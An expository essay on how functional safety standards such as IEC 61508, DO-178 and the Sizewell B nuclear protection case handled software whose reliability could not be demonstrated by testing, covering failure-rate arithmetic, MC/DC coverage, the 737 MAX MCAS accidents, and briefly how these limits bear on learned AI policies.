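# How functional safety standards absorbed software they could not fully verify, and which of their methods carry over to learned AI systems

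## Why software could not be verified the way hardware was

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. The basic guide from the International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC (2004), gives the example of an electric motor that might overheat. A heat sensor that cuts the power is functional safety, because the protection depends on the sensor and the switch working at the right moment. Better insulation also makes the motor safer, but it is not functional safety, because insulation does not have to respond to anything. Cutting the power to the motor and shutting down a nuclear reactor are both safety functions, meaning actions that bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there.

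Engineers specify what a safety function must do and how likely it must be to work. In another of the guide's examples, a rotating blade sits under a hinged cover, and lifting the cover by 5 mm or more must switch off the motor and stop the blade within one second. How likely the function must be to work depends on how bad the injury would be and how often someone lifts the cover.

Engineers could show that likelihood for valves, relays and switches. They measured how often components broke, drew fault trees (diagrams of how small failures combine into an accident) and added spare components where the total risk was too high. Then computers began to take over the same functions. In the early 1980s, Canada's CANDU reactors were among the first to use programmable computers to determine when the reactor should shut down, according to the British Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations'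 *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* (1997). Regulators of aircraft, reactors and industrial plant had to approve programs whose reliability nobody could demonstrate to the level required.

The problem has since returned with learned policies. In a learned policy, training on data or reward, rather than a programmer, produces the rule for choosing actions or outputs. A large language model is a learned policy, and the part of a driverless car that determines when to brake can be one too. In its report, the British committee had already advised against neural networks in high-integrity systems, on the grounds that their behaviour can be unpredictable and their recommendations hard to validate.

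### Random and systematic failures

A random failure is a hardware failure from wear or chance damage. Engineers cannot predict when a particular relay will fail, but they can measure the rate at which relays fail in bulk. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or code, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. Replacing the part with an identical one does not help, because the new part contains the same mistake. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes the definitions in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. According to the notes to those definitions, engineers can predict the rate of random failures with reasonable accuracy, but not the rate of systematic ones.

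Hardware has design mistakes too, but safety engineers left them out of their calculations for electromechanical equipment because they assumed good practice would remove them, as Thomas (2017) recounts in *Safety-Critical Systems*. That assumption was reasonable for simple equipment but not for software, whose failures are essentially all systematic and too common to ignore. Building the same thing in hardware did not help much, because the difficulty comes from complexity, and software mostly made complex designs easier to build. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that if a job needs a complicated design, a hardware version may be just as hard to validate.

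Software can have a failure rate even though it never wears out and a program that fails on some input will fail on that input every time. Littlewood (2000) argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that "systematic" describes how a fault turns into a failure, not when failures will happen. Suppose a program fails only when two sensor readings arrive in a certain combination. Nobody knows which combination it is, or someone would have fixed the fault, and nobody knows when the plant will next produce it. An observer therefore sees failures at irregular intervals, much as with a worn component.

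Software failure can also be modelled with the same formula as hardware failure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, derives it from p, the chance that the program fails on any one input, and K, the number of inputs per hour. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). For small p, this is very nearly 1 − e^(−Kpt), the formula for a component with a constant failure rate of Kp per hour.

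Some engineers reject this step. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object that p is usually not constant. They give the example of a program with a counter that overflows, so that it works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Another program mishandles leap days. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run without failure for 35,040 hours, until the end of 28 February 2020, and failed the next day. Industry remains split on the issue. IEC 61508 accepts statistical arguments about software, while DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, does not assign software a failure rate. The examples are reasons to trust a clean test record less than the formula suggests, so if Daniels and Tudor are right, the limits on testing are even tighter than the ones below.

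### How long a test has to run

The best result a test can give is no failures at all. How much does that prove? Let λ be the highest failure rate anyone would accept. A program exactly that bad has a chance e^(−λt) of getting through t hours without failing. To be confident to a degree C that the program is better than this, the tester has to keep going until a program that bad would have had only a 1 − C chance of surviving. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 1 − C gives

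t = −ln(1 − C) / λ

which is about 3/λ for 95% confidence and 4.6/λ for 99%. For a protection system, which acts only when something calls on it, the same rule works with demands in place of hours and the probability of failure on demand in place of λ.

To show with 95% confidence that a reactor protection system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, testers must run 3,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. At Sizewell B, a British reactor, each test of the protection system took about five minutes, so 3,000 tests would take about ten and a half days. Showing at most one failure in 10,000 demands with 99% confidence would take 46,000 tests and 160 days, which is expensive but possible. The aviation target for failures that could bring down an aircraft is one in a billion flight hours. Showing that with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about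 342,000 years.

According to Thomas, even the short test counts only if the inputs come in the same mix as in future use, the testers notice every dangerous failure, and the software does not change.

Mechanical engineers can use one severe test to cover many milder ones, because a bridge that survives a load of 10 tonnes will usually survive 5. The Advisory Committee's report contrasts this with software. A program's inputs usually have no equivalent of "load" or "less than", and a correct answer on one input does not guarantee a correct answer on its nearest neighbour.

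Another way to save time is to test many copies at once. Butler and Finelli worked this out for a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, which means an average of about ten billion hours between failures. (This is ten times stricter than one failure in a billion hours.) The expected time to a first failure is:

| Copies on test | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion | 1,141,550 |
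| 10 | 1 billion | 114,155 |
| 100 | 100 million | 11,415 |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 114 |

The last row is optimistic, because one failure is too little evidence for a verdict. To tell the system from one ten times worse, with only a few per cent risk of a wrong verdict, testers would have to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli thought a test could rarely include more than ten copies, because these fault-tolerant computers are expensive.

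The testing time does become manageable for a program that rarely receives inputs, because testers can feed them in one after another without waiting. Butler and Finelli calculated that at a tenth of a second per test, a system with one input a day would need 1.32 years to reach the same target, and one with a single input a month would need 16 days. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs every second, so testers have no gaps to skip. Slow systems also tend to need longer tests, and the five-minute tests at Sizewell B were 3,000 times as long as those in this calculation. Still, the long gaps between inputs are a large part of why a reactor's shutdown system is so much easier to test than an aircraft's flight controls.

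Computers have become far faster since 1993, so much more simulated testing is now practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this, but argue that the results can be trusted only as far as the simulator and the oracle, the means of deciding whether each output was correct. After enough simulated hours, a possible error in either becomes a bigger concern than the number of tests.

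### Why debugging records do not help enough

As programmers fix the failures found in testing, the time between failures tends to get longer. A reliability growth model fits a curve to these times and extends it to estimate the program's current reliability. The method is appealing because debugging already produces the data, and nobody has to run the finished version for thousands of years.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. One of the programs, A1, failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was removed and on fewer than one in 1,000 after the sixth. Each fix cut the failure probability about fourfold, so the points lie roughly on a straight line on a logarithmic scale. At ten inputs a second, the 10-hour mission target allows a failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, A1 would reach that target after 23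 bugs were removed. But a bug has to be found before it can be removed, and the 23rd would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

That is also with a generous assumption, namely that a line through six points holds for another eleven orders of magnitude.

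The underlying reason is that some faults cause failures far more often than others, and testing finds the frequent ones first. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the total time on test was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. Each improvement required proportionally more testing than the last. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Testing will find few of these faults, and a system may contain many of them.

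Littlewood thinks a more serious objection applies even where the target is modest. Every fix changes the design and may introduce a new fault worse than the old one. Most growth models assume that fixes work, or average out the bad ones. That is hard to defend for a safety system, since the damage from one bad fix has no upper limit. The Advisory Committee's report mentions a change to American telephone switches that seemed too small to need testing but took down long-distance service on the Eastern seaboard for several hours. Littlewood's conservative answer is to treat the program as new after each fix and count only the failure-free time since, so the tester again needs 3/λ of failure-free time.

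### What Littlewood and Strigini concluded

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini examined several kinds of evidence about software, including failure-free running, which they analyzed in Bayesian terms. An observer with no prior opinion who has seen a program run for t₀ hours without failing should put the probability that it will run another t hours without failing at t₀/(t₀ + t). The observer must therefore have seen a billion failure-free hours to give the program an even chance of running for a billion more.

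An observer who starts with strong reasons for confidence needs less testing. Those reasons could come from the development method's record. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, the same kind of reasoning puts the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successful projects in a row still leave a one in twelve chance that the eleventh falls short, and few methods had a documented record close to that long. Mathematical proof could also provide confidence, but proofs can contain errors, and a proof shows only that the program matches a formal description, which may itself be wrong about the world. Writing several versions of the program and letting them vote did not provide the needed confidence either, because Butler and Finelli had found that nobody could test whether the versions fail independently at the levels of reliability that matter.

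Combining all this evidence helps, but in their judgement by nowhere near the several orders of magnitude required. They concluded that no method existed for validating ultra-high dependability in systems that rely on complex software. Even if designers achieved such dependability, they would not know until the product had seen very extensive real use.

This claim is about what people can know in advance, and the software may still be excellent. According to the Advisory Committee's report, some aircraft software had run without failure for many years in hundreds of aircraft. But a regulator has to decide before those years have passed.

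In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that their 1993 paper had set no fixed limit on the reliability that could be claimed for software, although later writers often cited it for one, typically a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. They said that applying the same limit to every system would be absurd. How strong a claim anyone can support, and with how much confidence, depends on the system, the evidence about it, and what engineers know in general about systems of that type. A reactor protection system can in principle be a few lines of code with no operating system, while air traffic control runs on huge networks of interacting programs. Littlewood and Strigini did insist that each system has some limit, and that for some systems the official requirement lies well beyond it.

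### The choice regulators faced

Butler and Finelli called the situation "a terrible bind". Regulators could cautiously refuse the software, but that meant giving up some safety benefits that the older equipment could not provide, such as protecting an aircraft against some pilot errors. By 1997 the Advisory Committee's study group also expected reactor manufacturers to soon offer only plants that depended on safety-critical computers.

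One option was to claim for the software only what the evidence could support, and to design the rest of the plant so that this was enough. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, no safety case could assume a probability of failure on demand lower than 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software.

Another option was to keep the strict target and substitute other evidence for measurement, such as evidence that the developers had worked carefully. Littlewood and Strigini criticized this approach in civil aviation, writing that since nobody could prove the required figure, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted".

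## DO-178: grading aircraft software by the consequence of failure

Civil aviation kept its strict target but, instead of a measured failure rate, accepted evidence that the software was correct. DO-178 (1982), published by RTCA, an American non-profit that writes aviation standards, set out what this evidence should be. RTCA revised it as DO-178A in 1985 and DO-178B in 1992. The *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, dates the next revision, DO-178C, to 13 December 2011. The FAA accepts compliance with DO-178 as one way, though not the only way, to get aircraft software approved.

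The drafters had looked for a way to set numerical limits on software errors and given up. Littlewood and Strigini quote their explanation that no existing way of estimating how likely errors were to remain after checking was reliable enough for certification. So DO-178 sets no failure rate that a program has to meet.

DO-178's basic approach has changed little since 1992. RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, thought DO-178B struck the right balance between effort and confidence, and wanted to revise it "without raising the bar" (Pothon 2012, *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*). Much of the new material went into supplements on newer techniques such as mathematical proof.

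### The one-in-a-billion target

American regulations sort failures of aircraft systems into five categories, from catastrophic to no effect, and require worse failures to be less likely. A catastrophic failure, which would prevent continued safe flight and landing, must be "extremely improbable". FAA guidance explains this as so unlikely that it is not expected to happen during the entire life of all aircraft of one type, and gives a figure of about 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour as an aid to engineering judgement.

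The figure comes from simple arithmetic, which Rushby (2011) sets out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. Suppose a type has 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Together they fly

100 × 3,000 × 33 ≈ 10⁷ hours.

Suppose also that each aircraft has 10 systems, and that each system could fail catastrophically in 10 different ways. That makes 100 possible catastrophic failures. If the fleet is to suffer no more than about one of them in its whole life, each can have a rate of at most

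1 / (10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The accident record leads to the same figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Before aircraft depended heavily on software, they had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. That is about 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Divided equally among 100 possible failures, it is 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

Both calculations are rough, and the first is out of date, but regulators kept the figure. Some aircraft types now number in the thousands and fly for longer. Littlewood and Strigini consider a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying over 30 years. A single system that just meets the target has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once across the fleet. If there were 100 possible catastrophic failures, all at the limit, about ten would be expected over that period.

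The target also left out software faults, according to Littlewood and Strigini. Software needed some other rule.

### Levels and objectives

DO-178 grades software by the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft, and the grade is now usually called the design assurance level. Engineers first work out what would happen if each function stopped, malfunctioned or did something nobody intended. Malfunctions and unintended actions are often worse than a loss of function, since a crew can usually cope better with an autopilot that switches off than with one that steers the wrong way.

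| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerated rate of that effect, per flight-hour | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: prevents safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ | 66 |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ | 65 |
| C | Major: reduced control or redundancy, more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | 57 |
| D | Minor | no comparable figure | 28 |
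| E | No effect | none | 0 |

The objectives concern how people develop and check the software. Developers have to write plans and detailed requirements, trace every requirement to its code and tests, and review the results. At each level, people outside the development team have to do some of the checks. Developers can choose any methods that meet the objectives.

The tolerated failure rate is a hundred times lower at Level A than at Level B, but Level A has only one more objective, a form of testing called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Level A also requires more of the checks to be independent.

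### Modified condition/decision coverage

A decision is a point where what a program does next depends on whether an expression is true. The expression may combine several conditions, each true or false. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same.

Take a made-up fuel system with a valve that feeds the wing tanks from a central tank. The valve should open if the pump is working and either the left tank or the right tank is low. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

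| Test | Pump working | Left tank low | Right tank low | Valve opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the pump, and the outcome changes, so the pump alone can change the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the left tank, and tests 3 and 4 for the right. The number of tests avoided grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC can need as few as 11 tests.

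At Level B, the tests only have to make each decision come out both true and false. Tests 1 and 2 would do that. A program that ignored the right tank would pass both, but test 4 would catch it. But even all four tests would miss some mistakes. If the programmer had written "exactly one tank is low" instead of "either tank is low", the program would pass all four and then keep the valve shut when both tanks were low.

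Rushby finds three purposes in MC/DC. The obvious one is to test the code thoroughly. The other two come from the rule that developers must derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. The second is to make developers write requirements with nearly the same branches as the code, because nobody could derive test 4 from a requirement as general as "keep the wing tanks supplied". The third is to expose code that no test reaches. Such code has no requirement behind it, and code that looks unreachable has sometimes run anyway, in a situation the requirements did not cover.

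DO-178B did not state these purposes. The omission matters when a company asks to use another method, because the new method might test the code just as thoroughly but lose the other two benefits. The DO-178C committee planned to write down the reason for each objective early on, which would have helped settle some of its own debates. According to Pothon, the text came too late to help with those debates and went into a companion document.

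All of this assumes that a programmer turns requirements into branches. A learned policy's behaviour comes mostly from numerical weights, so testing every branch of the code that multiplies them would show little about how the policy behaves.

### From correctness to a failure rate

The tolerated failure rates in the table are probabilities, but the objectives all concern correctness. Why would more evidence of correctness make software suitable for a job with a lower tolerated failure rate? Rushby calls this a conundrum and thinks it has received far too little attention.

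The answer he favours goes back to work in the late 1990s, including Bertolino and Strigini's *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (1998). In their experience, people who build or approve life-critical software think of an extra check as raising the chance that the software has no dangerous faults, rather than as lowering its failure rate. Bertolino and Strigini called this chance the probability of perfection.

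A perfect program, in this sense, will never cause a dangerous failure, however long it runs. A correct program does what its requirements specify, but it is perfect only if those requirements were also right.

The probability of perfection is most useful for systems that have to work very many times. Bertolino and Strigini compared a reactor protection system with a flight-critical system on an airliner. The reactor system might face 60 demands in 30 years, so a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand gives it a 94% chance of never failing. A fleet of 400 airliners making 300 flights a year each would make 3.6 million flights over the same period. Even with a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight, the fleet would have only a 70% chance of avoiding a failure. To bring the risk of any failure below 10%, the probability per flight would have to be about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Showing that by testing with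 95% confidence would take about 100 million flights without a failure. But if an assessor had good reason to be 90% sure that the program was perfect, the risk would be at most 10% however many flights the fleet made.

Rushby uses the same idea to connect correctness with failure rates. A program is either perfect or imperfect, so the probability that it fails on a randomly chosen demand is

P(fails) = P(fails if perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails if imperfect) × P(imperfect).

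A perfect program never fails, so the first product is zero. Assessors usually know only upper limits for the two remaining numbers, which gives

P(fails) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(fails if imperfect).

Careful development lowers the first factor, and testing limits the second. Rushby notes that a full treatment must also justify estimating the two separately and deal with failures per hour as well as failures per demand.

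Nuclear regulators in effect set the first factor to 1 by assuming that the program is imperfect. They typically require enough testing to show that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. If they accepted that good development made the chance of imperfection less than one in ten, showing fewer than one failure in 100 demands would support the same claim with about a tenth of the testing. Aviation instead sets the second factor to 1 by assuming that an imperfect program will fail, so the entire claim rests on the program being perfect. To reach 10⁻⁹ this way, Level A development would have to leave a dangerous fault in only about one program in a billion.

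Rushby doubts that it does. By 2011, software had contributed to several serious incidents on systems with far less than a billion hours of use, so he puts the overall failure rate of recent aircraft software at perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Aircraft makers test complete systems very heavily, although they take no credit for this under DO-178B. He finds it plausible that this testing keeps the second factor below 10⁻³. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 10⁻³ gives 10⁻⁴ for the first factor, so Level A may reduce the chance of imperfection only to about one in 10,000.

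This is a rough estimate, and the 10⁻³ is close to a guess. If the testing were good enough to justify 10⁻⁴, the same calculation would leave only 10⁻³ for Level A. But even one in 10,000 would be very hard to establish directly. By the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods, it would take about 10,000 programs in a row without a dangerous fault. Bertolino and Strigini observed that nobody was collecting the relevant statistics.

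They also thought that a program should undergo some realistic testing even when there is a strong case that it is perfect, because if it isn't, it might be very unreliable. The first Space Shuttle software, for example, had a fault with more than a 1% chance of causing a synchronization error at start-up.

### The record in service

According to Rushby, as of 2011 nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. Warning systems that depend on software had also largely ended a type of accident that once accounted for half of all aviation deaths, in which disoriented pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground.

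In *Correctness by Construction*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Ladkin (2020) names three flights on which software could have caused the loss of the aircraft: one by a Malaysian Boeing 777 out of Perth in 2005 and two by Qantas Airbus A330s in 2008. He credits luck and the pilots' skill with saving the aircraft.

Rushby concluded from incident reports and anecdotal industry evidence that essentially all failures of flight software came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. Daniels and Tudor describe two accidents in which the software did what its requirements specified. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw after its software delayed the ground spoilers and reverse thrust, which help an aircraft stop, until both main landing gear legs registered weight on the wheels. In 2007 another A320 overran the runway at São Paulo. The pilot had pulled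 only one thrust lever into reverse because the other engine's reverser was known to be broken, but the software required both levers to be at idle or in reverse before either reverser could deploy.

These accidents also show how much the clean record depends on how it is defined. Both happened before 2011, and software requirements contributed to both. Daniels and Tudor make a narrower claim, that no aircraft in passenger service has been destroyed in an accident ascribed to DO-178B software failing to implement its requirements correctly. This is good evidence that DO-178B keeps coding mistakes out, but weaker evidence of perfection, which also depends on the requirements.

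Rushby suspects that the handover from aircraft engineers to software engineers is a weak point. The aircraft engineers carry out the safety analysis and write requirements for the whole system, which the software engineers turn into detailed requirements for the code. DO-178B requires evidence that the detailed requirements match the system requirements, but requirements that match can still be dangerous if the safety analysis was wrong.

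### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. Boeing added a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. It acted when a single angle-of-attack sensor gave a high reading while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

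The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes two 737 MAX crashes. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew countered each push, but only partly for the last few, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX read about 59 degrees higher than the right. MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

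Daniels and Tudor count these among the accidents in which the software met its requirements. The error was in judging how dangerous an unwanted activation would be. Boeing classified it as "major" in normal flight, which made MCAS Level C. Boeing chose this classification because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognize an unwanted stabilizer movement, pull the nose back up, and follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes switching off its electric motor. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

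Boeing had also checked the pilots' response in a simulator, but it only moved the stabilizer the way MCAS would and did not simulate a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and warnings that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to deal with all of this at once. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had the same fault, the captain switched off the stabilizer motor after MCAS had activated several times, and the crew landed safely. But the NTSB found that none of the three crews, including this one, responded as Boeing had assumed.

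Boeing had evidence that the pilots' reaction time mattered. According to a US Department of Transportation Inspector General's report quoted by Ladkin, Boeing's March 2016 assessment rated the event as hazardous, assuming that an average pilot would react in four seconds. If the pilot took more than ten seconds, the event would be catastrophic. Boeing then lowered the rating to major, reasoning that a typical flight was unlikely to be outside normal conditions when the event happened.

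That one step made a large difference to the design. Ladkin, citing his colleague Clive Leyman, says that no single component able to cause a hazardous failure may fail more often than 10⁻⁷ times per hour. He also cites an estimate that angle-of-attack sensors on the Boeing 747 last about 90,000 hours on average, a failure rate of about 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the sensors on the 737 MAX are similar, a single sensor failed about a hundred times too often for a hazardous function but was roughly reliable enough for a major one. A hazardous rating would have required Boeing to add protection against a failed sensor.

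Developing MCAS to Level A would probably not have helped by itself, because Level A testing checks the code against the same requirements. Daniels wrote in the same mailing-list discussion that the engineers seemed to have considered only a single activation, not repeated ones. The first three safety issues listed in the FAA (2022) review of the aircraft all concern what Boeing required the software to do. They were the reliance on a single sensor, the repeated commands, and how far MCAS could move the stabilizer.

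The process did not catch the problem even after the first crash. In January 2019 an FAA office began reviewing MCAS and its certification. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes the office's draft report, which found that Boeing had complied with every certification requirement but implied that the assumptions about pilots' reaction times were faulty. The draft was still under review when the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed.

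### The dispute over the safety record

Littlewood and Strigini criticized the "insufficient method" in 1993, long before these accidents. They argued that if the 10⁻⁹ target comes from a risk analysis of the aircraft, it has to cover every cause of failure, including software design mistakes. In their view, following guidelines on good practice fell far short of showing that software met that target.

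In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini recalled that some people had called their description of DO-178B a caricature, but they still thought its basic message was valid. They said others were now using their argument to defend DO-178B, claiming that regulators had been right not to require 10⁻⁹ because nobody could demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed, because they thought regulators and the public ought to know when confidence in a system is limited.

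The main counterargument is that the method seems to have worked. Daniels and Tudor wrote in 2022 that nearly 30 years of service had shown DO-178B and DO-178C to be sufficient for certifying software. Even Strigini (2025) counts scheduled air transport among the areas with "remarkably safe operation".

This record is too short to show that any one program meets the target of one failure in a billion hours. Daniels and Tudor put the world's fleet at 27,012 commercial jets, which would fly about 81 million hours a year at 3,000 hours each. Even if every jet ran the same program, it would take about 37 years without a failure to show a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence. Different types run different software, so no single program has a record anywhere near that long. The record does show that dangerous coding faults in certified software are rare, which is a considerable achievement,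 though less than the target requires.

It is also hard to tell how much of this achievement is due to DO-178. Rushby gives several other possible reasons for it. Investigators study every accident carefully, and the lessons go into later standards. Few companies build aircraft systems, and most of them have long experience and a strong safety culture. Boeing and Airbus have traditionally worked closely with their suppliers. Rushby concludes that the approach seems to work rather well, but nobody knows exactly how well or why.

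Regulatory oversight is another of Rushby's explanations, but the 737 MAX has made it less convincing. The FAA delegates much of the checking to FAA-approved engineers employed by the manufacturers. Rushby acknowledged that this looks like a fox guarding a henhouse, but thought such engineers might know their systems better than outsiders could. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* reports that the Inspector General later found Boeing's internal certification organization not "adequately independent" and documented cases of managers pressing it to approve work without enough time for review. Safety engineers still disagree about how much weak oversight contributed to the crashes. Daniels called it a fallacy to explain them by a lack of FAA oversight, and Ladkin replied that a congressional committee had put it first among six major failings.

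The defence that aircraft change slowly also has limits, because their software changes faster than they do. Passenger aircraft are all fundamentally similar, and major innovations come in generations 10 or 20 years apart, which gives a committee time to update a common standard. But Rushby cites a historical trend in which flight software doubles in size every two years. If the number of faults per line stays the same, the number of dangerous faults will grow at the same pace, and a good record with smaller programs will be weaker and weaker evidence that the new ones are safe.

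## Sizewell B: capping the claim for software and adding a simple backup

Britain's nuclear regulator, then called the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), allowed a computer-based protection system at Sizewell B but accepted only a modest claim for its software's reliability. A second protection system, which contained no software, provided much of the remaining reliability required. Sizewell B, a pressurized water reactor on the Suffolk coast, began supplying electricity in the mid-1990s.

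In June 1989 an MP asked about the safety of reactors that would depend "solely on computer systems". The minister replied that Sizewell B would have a computer-based primary system to protect against all faults and a non-computerised secondary system to cover "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, the parliamentary record, 1989). These were the faults that engineers expected more often.

### The two protection systems

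A reactor protection system's basic job is to detect when a measurement passes a limit, then drop control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction and start the pumps and valves that keep the fuel cool. Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station* lists neutron flux, coolant flow and steam generator water level among the measurements for the primary system. The software ran on Intel 8086 processors in an endless loop of fixed length. On each pass it read the data, did its calculations, checked the results and set the outputs.

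Both systems had four channels and acted on a signal from any two. One broken channel therefore could not shut down the reactor by mistake or prevent a shutdown that the other three signalled. This works well against random failures but not against a mistake in software that all four channels share, because all four will fail in the same way at the same moment.

According to Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, the primary system not only compared measurements with limits but also tested its own hardware and managed its spare channels so that it would rarely be out of service. These extra functions brought the program to about 100,000 lines, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that a program of that size had no faults. The secondary system was hard-wired and far simpler.

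### Dividing up the target

Why was one system not enough? Welbourne, in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, gives the general argument. He had worked for NNC, a company that helped to demonstrate the integrity of Sizewell B's computer systems to the NII. Many national regulators want the total frequency of radioactive releases to be below about one in a million years. Some faults, such as a loss of feedwater, can happen up to ten times a year. If the protection fails with probability p each time, then

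10 × p ≤ 10⁻⁶, so p ≤ 10⁻⁷.

Welbourne gave 10⁻⁷ as a round figure for reactors in general, not as Sizewell B's own target. He thought nobody could justify better than about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for a single system, with or without software, because people make mistakes in design, manufacture and operation that affect every copy of the equipment. Reaching 10⁻⁷ therefore requires two different systems, whose failure probabilities multiply if they fail independently.

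At Sizewell B, the primary system had to have a probability of failure on demand no worse than 10⁻³, a requirement ten times weaker than the 10⁻⁴ that British guidelines allowed. With 10⁻³ from the software, the secondary system would need a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, which is within Welbourne's limit for one well-made system, to bring the pair to his figure of 10⁻⁷.

Rare faults do not need this much protection. If a fault happens once in 10,000 years and the primary system fails on one demand in 1,000, a release happens once in ten million years, even with no backup. So it made sense for the secondary system to cover only the more frequent faults, which helped keep it simple.

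A claim of 10⁻³ is also weak enough to test, since about 3,000 simulated demands without a failure would support it with 95% confidence. But the NII did not want to rest its decision on such a test, so most of the case had to come from other evidence. According to the Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations, the NII held that no analysis could predict whether software met a reliability target, and that nobody had yet proven the testing methods well enough to settle the question.

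### The evidence the NII asked for

The NII used what it called a special case procedure. *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992), by two NII inspectors, described the procedure while the assessment was under way. It applied to equipment important to safety whose technology ruled out the usual ways of demonstrating its integrity. The operator, Nuclear Electric, had to build a case with several separate "legs", so that a weakness in one kind of evidence would not invalidate the whole argument. According to Hansard, a minister later told Parliament that the NII wanted excellence of production, independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing. The NII also published its requirements.

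For production, the NII looked for developers to follow accepted standards, such as IEC 880, a 1986 standard for software in reactor safety systems. It also wanted developers to be able to trace each design feature back to a requirement. If designers added a function along the way, they had to add it to the requirements too.

Much of the independent checking took place after the software was written. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes the static analysis, in which analysts studied the code without running it. They used a set of tools called MALPAS, which can work out how a piece of code's outputs depend on its inputs. Analysts can then compare the result with a mathematical specification. Unlike a test, this analysis covers every possible input to the piece of code.

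Analysts study the source code that programmers write, but the reactor runs machine code that a compiler has produced from it and engineers have stored in memory chips. A compiler fault could introduce an error into a program that had passed every check. Pavey and Winsborrow of Nuclear Electric, whose 1992 paper Ward cites, therefore worked on showing that the code in the chips was equivalent to the source code.

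*Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes the next step, a test programme planned for the second half of 1992 with a rig built by Rolls-Royce and Associates. The rig fed the equipment randomly chosen sequences of signals like those sensors might produce as a fault developed. The testers used only one of the four channels, so the results were evidence about the software but not about the voting between channels.

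Welbourne reports that the Canadian regulator had similar tests done at the Darlington reactors, to demonstrate about 10,000 successful shutdowns. If none of the tests failed, we can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 3 × 10⁻⁴, but not that it is below 10⁻⁴.

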